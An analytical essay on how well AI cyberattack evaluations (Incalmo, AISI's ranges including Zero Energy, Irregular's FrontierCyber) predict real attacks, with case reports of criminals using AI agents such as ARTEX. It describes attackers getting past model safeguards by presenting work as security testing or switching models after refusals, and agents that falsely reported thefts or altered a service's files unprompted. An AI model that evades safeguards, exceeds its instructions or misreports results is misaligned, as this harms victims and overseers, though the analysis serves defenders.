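In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) measured how much a purpose-built set of tools adds to a model's score. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 in two ways on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. In the first, the model typed its own commands, following instructions the team had written with an expert at a leading AI company. In the second, it chose broad steps, such as scanning the network or moving to another machine, and a tool layer called Incalmo carried them out.

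Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the system reached at least one important machine or file in any trial. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three without it. No successful attack cost more than $15 in model fees.

Further experiments on ten of the networks suggest that much of this success depended on the software. When the team took away the broad steps and left 19 smaller predefined actions, none of the ten models tested succeeded on any network. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models without it succeeded on two. On three networks, the team also replaced all of Incalmo's fixed programs with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the system failed on each. The 37 successes therefore reflect the combination of Sonnet 4 and code that experts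 had written for the steps that were hardest for models.

That result supports the critics' second premise about as strongly as any result could, but it gives less support to their first, that attackers lack these affordances. Singer and colleagues published all their code, so anyone can download the tool layer that made the difference. They hope it will help defenders test their own networks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has pointed out that the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and that threatening a real network would require new ones. An attacker would have to pay a programmer to build them.

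Newer models need the toolkit less. Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only standard open-source security software. On a network that imitated the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Sonnet 4.5 obtained all the simulated personal records in two of five trials. Sonnet 4, working without the Incalmo toolkit on the same scenario, had taken data from only one of the database servers. But Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in Anthropic's test. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, published in January, Schneier (2026) quoted the report and said models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

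The Equifax result is weaker evidence that models can do without hints. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 instantly recognised the flaw and wrote working code without looking anything up, but the flaw is famous, and public accounts of it go back to 2017. The original attackers used it two months after its disclosure. A model facing a flaw that new would probably need to be given a description or search for one.

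Further training can also make a model more skilled, and the gains can be as large as those from tools. *Feyospace-v1* describes training three open-weight models on cyber tasks and testing them on CyberGym before and after. The weakest rose from 9.75% to 51.29%, the next from 29.07% to 50.07%, and the strongest only from 54.51% to 63.24%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but one possible explanation is that the training mostly taught skills the strongest model already had. An attacker might have no reason to do this training anyway, since he could download GLM-5.3, which scored 80.6% without it.

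### Budget

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests with two different budgets. On narrow tasks, which test single skills, AISI gives a model five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. On cyber ranges, it gives ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, 40 times the limit for a narrow-task attempt. A full range run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs at the highest of these prices cost about $850, which many individuals could afford, let alone organised groups.

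More tokens help only up to a point. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from this whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain such a long plan.

Other tests have varied the budget while keeping the model the same. On the ExploitGym benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25 with two hours per task and 35 with six, according to the same compilation that lists its CyberGym result. Wang and colleagues kept the step limit fixed and varied how much a model reasoned before acting, on a random 300 of their tasks. With more reasoning, GPT-5 rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly. The value of a larger budget evidently depends on how well the model uses it, so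 an evaluator can't infer one model's gain from another's.

AISI's 2.5-million-token limit on narrow tasks gives a model fewer tokens than an attacker could buy. AISI uses these tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly 100% of the longest tasks even under the limit. AISI said that lifting it would push success rates too high for a reliable estimate. The limit is therefore sensible for measuring a trend, but an attacker has no reason to observe it. The critics' first premise is wrong about token budgets, and the scores may well be too low.

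AISI ran its full set of narrow tasks with 50 million tokens each, twenty times the earlier budget, and found that each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. The larger budget therefore didn't change the models' ranking, but it may have changed their success rates.

None of these comparisons covers starting access. UK AISI's ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network, so a range score doesn't measure how often a model would have got in by itself. UK AISI also notes that in its tests of Mythos Preview, it explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access.

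### Repeated attempts

If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and an attacker who stops at the first success needs 1/*p* runs on average. With a success rate of 5%, ten runs give a 40% chance and fifty give 92%. At $20 a run, the expected cost of one success is 20 ÷ 0.05 = $400. That is an average and doesn't guarantee anything. An attacker with exactly $400 can afford twenty runs, which gives him a 64% chance, and to reach 90% he needs 45 runs, or $900.

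GPT-4's 87% success rate in the study by Fang and colleagues counts a task as solved if any of five tries succeeded. Its success rate per run was 40%. Runs cost $3.52 on average, so each success cost about $8.80. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts, but Meta gave the model no guidance on the intermediate steps.

Real attempts are often correlated, which makes the formula overstate the chance of at least one success. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times. GPT-5.5's average success rate on the web applications was 16.1%. If every run on every task had independently had that chance, three runs would have produced at least one success on 41% of tasks, but the actual figure was 28.2%. On the networks, the formula predicts 68%, and the actual figure was 43.9%. The main reason is probably that tasks differ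 in difficulty. A model may find one flaw on nearly every run but never find a different one.

If attacks succeed in 10% of runs against half of all targets and never succeed against the other half, the average success rate is still 5%. But fifty runs against one randomly chosen target have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, while the simple formula gives 92%.

An attacker who can move to a new target after each failure doesn't have this problem. If he tries fifty different targets once each, his chance of at least one success is again 92%, because he has an average 5% chance of succeeding against each new target. The simple arithmetic is therefore about right for a criminal who will take any victim, but it overstates the chance of success for a spy who needs one particular network.

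Attackers can also vary their attempts. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds with similar success rates. Together, the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double what the best one solved alone.

Detection limits repetition in another way. Suppose each failed run has a probability *d* of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that he ever succeeds, however many runs he can pay for, is

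*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *d*)

With *p* at 5% and *d* at 20%, this is 21%. The first ten runs already give the attacker a 19% chance, so paying for another forty would add almost nothing. The 20% is invented, but Liu and colleagues found that agents repeatedly triggered decoy machines and left warnings in the logs. Detection limits an attacker less if he searches published source code for flaws on his own computer, because nobody else sees his failed attempts, and his main limit is then the cost of the runs.

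### Whether next year's model will need the same help

If a model can reach a goal only with a hint, a special tool or a very large budget, testing it with that help gives early warning when the next year's model can manage without it. Otherwise, the warning is premature. To find out which, researchers would need scores on the same tasks with the help one year and without it the next. The closest evidence comes from the Incalmo toolkit. In early tests, models using it fully or partly compromised nine of ten networks, but they achieved almost nothing without it. Sonnet 4.5, a later model, made progress with standard tools on at most four of the nine networks that Anthropic used. A prediction that the next models would manage without the toolkit would therefore have been right for some networks but wrong for most.

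Scores that depend on a large budget look like a better forecast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with the 2.5-million-token limit held fixed. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. A narrow task that a model can barely finish within the limit this year will probably fit easily next year. AISI has no comparable estimate for whole ranges, where a model has to sustain a plan through dozens of steps.

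Hints are the hardest kind of help for a newer model to do without, because it still has to find the details of each particular target. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws it was tested on when given descriptions of them. Two years later GPT-5.5, working unaided on different and perhaps harder tasks, averaged 16.1% on web applications. Liu and colleagues traced most of GPT-5.5's failures there to poor exploration. It found 35% of the flaws that lay two steps into an application but only 11% of those six steps in. Evaluators could track the six-step figure from one model to the next to judge when hints will stop mattering.

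| Affordance | Measured effect | Do newer models still need it? | What it costs an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a known flaw | 7% to 87% (GPT-4, 2024) | Less for famous flaws, which a model may know already; probably yes for recent ones | Nothing once it is public |
| Location and type of flaws in web applications | 16.1% to 33.0% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | Yes, though models now find some unaided | Little if the flaw is public; otherwise time and computing to search for it |
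| Purpose-built tools | 3 to 37 of 40 networks (Sonnet 4, 2025) | On five of nine networks for Sonnet 4.5 | Free to download, plus programming to adapt them |
| Further training | 9.75% to 51.29% for a weak model, 54.51% to 63.24% for a stronger one (2026) | Stronger models gained less | Training data, computing and skill, or nothing if a better open-weight model is available |
| Longer runs | 25 to 35 on ExploitGym with three times as long (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) | Hardly on AISI's narrow tasks; yes on its ranges | About $1 to $85 for 100 million tokens |
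| Repeated attempts | 16.1% on average, 28.2% for any success in three (GPT-5.5, 2026) | Yes, since results still vary from run to run | The price of each run, and the risk of detection on a live network |

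## What the tests leave out: defenders, safeguards and ordinary networks

The critics' third premise, that capability tests omit obstacles a real attacker would meet, was true of UK AISI's early cyber ranges. AISI described them as simulated networks in which experts had arranged vulnerabilities into a chain of steps, so a route to the goal always existed. The networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and triggering an alert carried no penalty.

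Even so, models found these ranges hard until the spring of 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described that model as a step up over earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But it failed on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT network before reaching the industrial equipment. By May, Help Net Security reported, Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. (A change from three successes in ten to six could easily be chance.)

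AISI said these results did not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. A critic could accept these results and still object that few valuable targets are so poorly protected. AISI later built a series of harder ranges, and its results on the hardest, Zero Energy, partly address that objection.

### A hardened network with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. Help Net Security's article *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists some of the protections. The network keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate, and administrators have a dedicated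 workstation. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, runs automatically.

The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and prove it by producing a scrambled form of the administrator's password. It started on a machine with standard security-testing software and a network connection but no login details. AISI told it the objective but gave it no hints or internet access.

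According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the models also had to find attack paths that nobody had planted. This addresses a fair complaint about the older ranges, where a persistent model always had something to find. It also makes failure harder to interpret, because if every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

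| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have fitted within AISI's 100 million token limit on earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

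Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. That uncertainty is minor. The larger problem is that all 23 successes come from a single network, Zero Energy. If it contains one weakness that the Astra models can reliably find, they will succeed on it every time and might still fail on a different network of similar quality. More runs on the same range would not resolve this, but testing on a second network would help.

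AISI reported that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. In the Incalmo experiments of 2025, models had depended on programs that experts wrote for them. The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI regards the new behaviour as support for OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

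### Conditions that helped the models

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's article *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and requires separate verification for its cyber functions. A 100% success rate is far too high an estimate for attackers who can't get past those controls, and the test doesn't measure how many can.

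This discount may not last long. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with comparable cyber ability during 2027. He bases this on UK AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. But AISI has warned that its comparison, which runs to February 2026, can't show whether open models will repeat the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The same doubt presumably applies to Astra. If Haigh is right, the absence of safeguards makes the test unrealistic for less than a year or so.

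AISI also turned off a group of the network's Windows protections, including one that guards login credentials, because they worked badly on simulated hardware. The systems lacked security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. Both conditions made the network easier to attack than one run by a careful organisation. The missing fixes are less unusual, since many organisations take weeks or months to install fixes, and the NCSC still has to urge them to do it within hours.

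An error in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI acknowledges that they began from "a position of assumed compromise", a passage quoted by Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. As on AISI's earlier ranges, the result is therefore only weak evidence about whether the models can break into a network from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

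The mistake is also weak evidence about real networks. AISI, a specialist company and the NCSC worked on this network for months and still missed a serious configuration error. Organisations with less time and expertise probably make more such errors.

The goal was also narrow. A run ended when the model recovered the administrator's credential, whereas a criminal would still have to steal data or disable systems, perhaps while staying hidden. Much of that work is likely to be easier for an intruder with administrative control than what came before, so I expect this omission to matter less than the others.

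The largest omission is a security team. The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them. A rough calculation shows why this matters when an attack takes many hours. Suppose a team has a 5% chance in each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting him out. An attack that needs *t* hours then finishes with probability

0.95ᵗ

which is 11% at GPT-6 Astra's median time, 45% at GPT-6.2 Astra's and 76% for the fastest run. The 5% is invented, and a real team would have less to notice while a model was working on the attacker's own machine. But the calculation also shows something that the scores hide. Both Astra models solved every completed run, so by that measure they are equal, yet the faster one would be considerably more dangerous to a company whose defenders react slowly.

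The models also had no reason to avoid detection, since their instructions contained only the objective. Any alerts they triggered are a poor guide to how a model would behave if an attacker told it to stay hidden. Such a model might trigger fewer alerts and take longer.

### Conditions that held them back

AISI says the models might do better with an improved scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding them. Its test also did not establish how useful they would be to a human attacker. The models were at a further disadvantage because they had no internet access, which an attacker's model could use to look up documentation and recent research.

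The Astra models already had a 100% success rate, so this extra help could only have made their attacks quicker or cheaper, or helped on a harder network. The omission matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time but might have succeeded if a specialist had corrected its mistakes. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that an expert could not use it against a similar network.

The test range differs from ordinary networks in ways that make attacks easier in some respects and harder in others. It is small and has no real users, cloud services or accumulation of old systems. Its size leaves a model less to search, but an attacker can often deceive real users, and old systems may have flaws that nobody can fix. Haigh thinks the range may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

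The effect of leaving out cloud services is harder to guess. AISI concedes that a network run entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today, and skill at attacking one may not carry over to the cloud. AISI also tested several models on a single cloud platform, its own, which was in real use and had not been designed to be broken into. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. The search cost under £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

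### How far the result carries

AISI calls its findings a conservative estimate that people should read "as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The findings are a floor on the models' capability, since the models did at least this well and a range they solve every time cannot measure anything beyond that. But the models could do worse in a real attack, because the real target has defenders. In the notation used earlier, *E* is a lower bound on *A*, the best that someone could do at the test task, but *R*, performance in the real attack, may still be below *E*.

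AISI itself says that an attacker would have to get past safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the network, and avoid or outpace any security team. Haigh says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of British company networks. He bases this on the test and on the weak security that the NCSC commonly finds, and he doesn't say how large the share is. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he writes that the progress of these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", and advises them to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The measures he recommends,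 such as removing unneeded internet access, monitoring continuously and keeping tested backups, are familiar and would be worth taking even if Zero Energy overstated the danger.

Some press coverage was less careful, which slightly supports the critics' premise about readers. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which was its fastest run and about a third of the median time. Engadget gave both times but wrote that the model "broke in on the first try", although the configuration error had already put it partly inside. Mathur erred in the other direction by describing Zero Energy as weakly defended, which is how AISI describes The Last Ones.

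### Real products instead of a simulated company

FrontierCyber, a test suite from the AI security testing company Irregular, avoids some of the problems of simulated networks. It gives models a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no prescribed route. Irregular worked with OpenAI to run GPT-6 Astra on the suite, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's results with GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same 226 challenges.

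| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty predictions don't match the models' results. The Elite result is still informative, since neither model solved any of those challenges.

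These are the same two models that scored 0% and 100% on Zero Energy. On FrontierCyber's 226 varied targets, the newer model solved about two and a half times as many as the older one, which is a large improvement but much smaller than the jump on Zero Energy. Because Zero Energy tests a single network, a moderate gain in ability can turn certain failure into certain success. FrontierCyber is probably the better guide to how much the models improved, and Zero Energy to whether a model can sustain a long attack.

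GPT-6 Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in real products, so these findings can't be attributed to an artificial network. One flaw, in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages alter or delete them. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the organisations concerned.

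But FrontierCyber sometimes removes defences. GPT-6 Astra also found a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised web page. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to get through it. Irregular concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That doesn't contradict AISI's description of Zero Energy as hardened, because AISI's network lacked several protections and Irregular was mostly testing individual products.

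### Experiments with something to avoid

Testing a flaw in a database or a phone doesn't require a security team to be present, so FrontierCyber can't fill the gap that Zero Energy leaves. Another of Irregular's suites comes closer, with 22 short "atomic" challenges that cover network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in the first two areas, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% in evasion, compared with 51% for Sol.

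Between these two models, the ability to break into systems improved a good deal, but the ability to evade defences apparently did not. This is weak evidence because there were so few challenges. If the pattern holds more widely, though, results from undefended ranges will increasingly overstate what models can do against organisations that monitor for attacks.

Research on decoys supports the same conclusion. A decoy is a fake machine, file or account with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Liu and colleagues' agents often triggered decoys. Horizon3 claims that AI models take them 92% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers, but the company sells security testing and benefits from a striking figure. If these rates were accurate, and if taking a single decoy on the route ended the attack, a model that always succeeded on an undefended range would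 get through 8% of the time, compared with 63% for an equally skilled human tester.

Even a sound figure might not stay valid, because attackers can warn a model about decoys, and developers may train models to be more suspicious for innocent reasons, such as making them harder to deceive online. Defenders can also improve their decoys.

Some experiments have included active defenders. In one series, AI agents imitating known state-linked hacking groups attacked two simulated networks defended by monitoring software and other AI agents. All ten attacks on the company network compromised at least two machines, and at least one compromised twelve, so an active defence doesn't guarantee safety. But the researchers were studying whether analysts can still identify attackers by their methods, and an attacker can compromise a machine without completing the attack. AI defenders may also be much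 better or worse than a human team.

### Which way the omissions push the score

The table shows the likely direction of each error that comes from using Zero Energy's success rate to predict how often the same model would succeed against a real company.

| Condition in the test | Likely error in the prediction | Evidence on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Too high for ordinary customers; none for users of an equally capable open-weight model | Not measured in this test |
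| No security team | Too high where a capable team is on duty | Small or indirect tests of evasion and decoys |
| Start partly inside the network | Too high for attacks from outside | AISI plans to test both positions |
| Protections off and fixes missing | Too high for careful organisations | Not measured |
| No human help, internet or improved scaffold | Too low, mainly for models that failed | Large effects of tools and information in other tests |
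| No real users or old systems | Probably too low | The NCSC's judgement of ordinary networks |
| No cloud services | Unclear | One case on AISI's own platform |

The critics are right that the tests omit obstacles, and the most important is probably a security team. A score from a range without defenders may greatly overstate the risk to a large bank whose staff watch its network day and night. The range was closer to conditions at a small firm where nobody reads the alerts, and it may have had better technical protections than such a firm has.

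Researchers have measured the effect of hints and tools by running the same model with and without them, and AISI could measure the effect of defenders in the same way. The Zero Energy range is now well suited to this because GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve undefended runs. If its success rate fell when a security team was added, the drop would give a direct estimate of how much the team helped. On a range that models rarely solve, the score could hardly fall any lower.

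## What real attackers have been found using

Critics' first premise is that capability tests give a model tools and budgets that most attackers lack. Research on ordinary criminals largely supported this until the end of 2025. In the autumn of 2026, security companies recovered instructions, token counts and stolen files from attackers' servers. Some of those attackers had free scaffolds and far more tokens than AISI allowed per run on its earlier cyber ranges.

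### Criminals who got little out of AI

Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented a study of the cybercrime community from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. Sellers on its forums offered "dark AI" products, which they claimed to have built or retrained for crime. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, the products caused some early excitement but have made little difference. Many aspiring criminals also tried ordinary tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but most lacked the basic technical skills to use them effectively.

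Collier added that most of the coding in cybercrime is the administration and simple engineering that any small start-up needs, rather than hacking. A model will often help with that work even with its safeguards intact. A cyber range therefore tests a skill that many of these people rarely use, and a better scaffold might not have helped them much.

In its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), the security company Check Point reached a similar view of the criminal products. The market for them grew and then shrank as buyers found them technically weak. A breach at one seller, WormGPT, exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers, so there had been plenty of demand. Attackers who ran open-weight models on their own machines complained of mistakes and expensive hardware, and most went back to commercial services.

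One ransomware group, The Gentlemen, had listed over 330 victims by May 2026. Its members talked about running a local model on stolen data but admitted they didn't know how. The group's administrator built a management tool in three days with AI's help, but warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

Forums are a poor place to look for the most capable attackers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) acknowledges that people who combine expertise with disciplined use of AI leave far fewer traces there. In August 2026 another security company, Flashpoint, reported that criminals were using AI every day and that much of their tooling, including custom models without safeguards, had disappeared from public view. This is hard to reconcile with Check Point's finding that self-hosting was mostly talk. Flashpoint's analysts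 found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), but counting posts also measures discussion, and Collier found much more enthusiasm than effective use.

### Skilled operators with commercial models

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of the operation by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. ZeroFox (2025) reported that the attackers tried about 30 organisations and got into four.

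Anthropic later concluded that the scaffold set this campaign apart. The group used about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic rated medium risk, but its agent could chain them. A test with a bare chat interface would have missed that advantage. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the work at first, but because the company controlled the model, it could end the campaign later.

A single operator breached nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (Nimish, 2026) attributes the finding to Gambit and reports that the systems reached included tax records, civil registry data, patient files and electoral infrastructure. According to Check Point (2026), the attacker took 400 million records using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had found none of the flaws in BountyBench when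 it worked without a report. Claude Code may have done the harder work in Mexico, but the case shows that a low unaided score can be a poor guide to what a practised user can do with a model.

Google reported in May 2026 that a criminal group had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw. Such a group would not need the published descriptions that helped GPT-4 so much in 2024. A month later, testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a group with suspected links to China that had used agents against Asian technology companies. The group had combined open-source tools with a memory system, which let its agent map a target and choose its next tool by itself.

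Other attackers had to complete their attacks themselves. In one campaign, an agent running on a DeepSeek model surveyed targets and listed weaknesses but stalled when it reached login barriers. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that the attacker then used the agent's findings to break in by hand and steal data. On a cyber range, that agent would have scored as a failure at the point where it stalled, even though it had completed several steps of the attack, which CSIS compares to rungs on a ladder. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* likewise describes AI as a way to work more efficiently at scale, not a replacement for technical skill.

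### A free scaffold

Attackers have used ARTEX, a ready-made scaffold, since at least August 2026, according to an FBI alert of 13 November that Infosecurity Magazine (2026) summarised. ARTEX has no model of its own, so an operator connects it to one and sets a goal in ordinary language. Its agents then divide up the work, run security tools and record what they find. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026 for authorised security testing.

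The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a breach in South Korea on 7 October, and the developer then denied involvement and withdrew the code. Other users had already made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Lukošiūtė and Swanda had advised evaluators to watch for when attackers could easily assemble agent systems. By autumn 2026, attackers clearly could, at least as far as the software was concerned.

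Nobody knows how many attackers use ARTEX. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted it, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet. Censys counted 1,465 exposed control panels. About 650 of those sat in two blocks of identical hosting, which left roughly 815 distinct installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Censys found other suspicious tools on 155 of the 1,465 machines but cautioned that not every exposed copy is malicious, as reported in TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). Both scans miss copies behind firewalls.

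The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, 2026). The alert also describes intrusions that gained privileged access in under three hours. That figure matches Microsoft's account of a state-aligned group active since 2021, so it is not evidence of what beginners can do. A fair test of the FBI's claim would compare beginners with and without ARTEX.

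The South Korean attacks are closer to what the FBI had in mind. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried them out for money. He used DeepSeek v4.1-flash as the main model in ARTEX, and GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in further Claude Code sessions. Two financial institutions reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The FBI puts the total at about 67,000. He also asked Claude to help him find online groups where he could sell the data, which suggests he was not an established data thief, though CrowdStrike did not assess his technical skill.

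### Inside ten operators' records

The best evidence on budgets and autonomy comes from ten misconfigured ARTEX installations that exposed their full databases, which let Check Point's researchers read the operators' instructions and follow what the agents did. IT-Online and *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (Spider's Web) describe three of the campaigns.

| Targets | Duration | What the operator did | What the agents obtained |
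|---|---|---|---|
| Ten services that sign unofficial iPhone apps | About two weeks | Set the goal, then mostly asked about progress | More than 300 signing certificates, three of which passed every check |
| 13 sites that trade game accounts | About five days | Gave an initial instruction | More than 190,000 sets of login data, of which about 3.3% of a sample still worked |
| 292 targets connected with cryptocurrency payments | Four days | Set the goals and later let the agents look for more victims | Access to some systems and databases, but no money |

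In the certificate campaign, the agents processed about 36 billion tokens, or 3.6 billion per target if divided evenly. Check Point estimated the cost at $700 to $1,500 from DeepSeek's official prices. The same number of tokens would have cost about $30,600 at the rate AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6. The campaign used 360 times the 100 million tokens in a full AISI range run, but this ratio is approximate because agents reread a lot of their own notes and researchers may count that text differently. Even if the ratio were ten times too high, this attacker would still have used more tokens than an evaluator's run.

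The operator got only three usable certificates. Based on Check Point's cost estimate, each required $230 to $500 in model fees. Whether the operator made a profit depends on what buyers would have paid.

The cryptocurrency campaign used 167.5 million tokens, or about 570,000 for each of its 292 targets. AISI allows more than four times as much for one attempt at a narrow task. This attacker spread a small budget over many targets, so his failure is weak evidence of what the model could have done with a larger one. (The count works out at only about 420 tokens for each of the campaign's 400,791 messages, which is very few for agents that reread their notes, so it may leave some text out.)

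But more tokens might not have solved the attacker's main problem, which was that some agents reported successful thefts while his wallet stayed empty. They did so because a website had returned a message saying "success". In a capability test, the evaluator usually checks whether the model reached the goal. An attacker has to check this himself, and this one had left his agents unsupervised.

The campaign was harmful even though it wasn't profitable. One agent discovered that it could alter the files through which a service distributed iPhone apps, and did so without being told to. Somebody later restored the original file, and Check Point found no evidence that the operator gained from the change. Risk estimates should use the victim's loss, which can be much larger than the attacker's gain.

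Models from the DeepSeek Flash family were the most common in the ten databases. The FBI attributes their popularity to adequate ability, low cost and a lack of visible guardrails when users present the work as security testing. A model from this family scored well below Kimi K3 on the CyberGym benchmark, so attackers were not simply choosing the strongest open-weight model. A test with the strongest model and a large budget overstates the strength of the models these operators had and may understate their budgets.

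Three of the ten installations also had American models. Check Point saw safeguards intervene only with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. How much the safeguards protected his targets depends on how much worse those models were than Opus 5.5 for that work.

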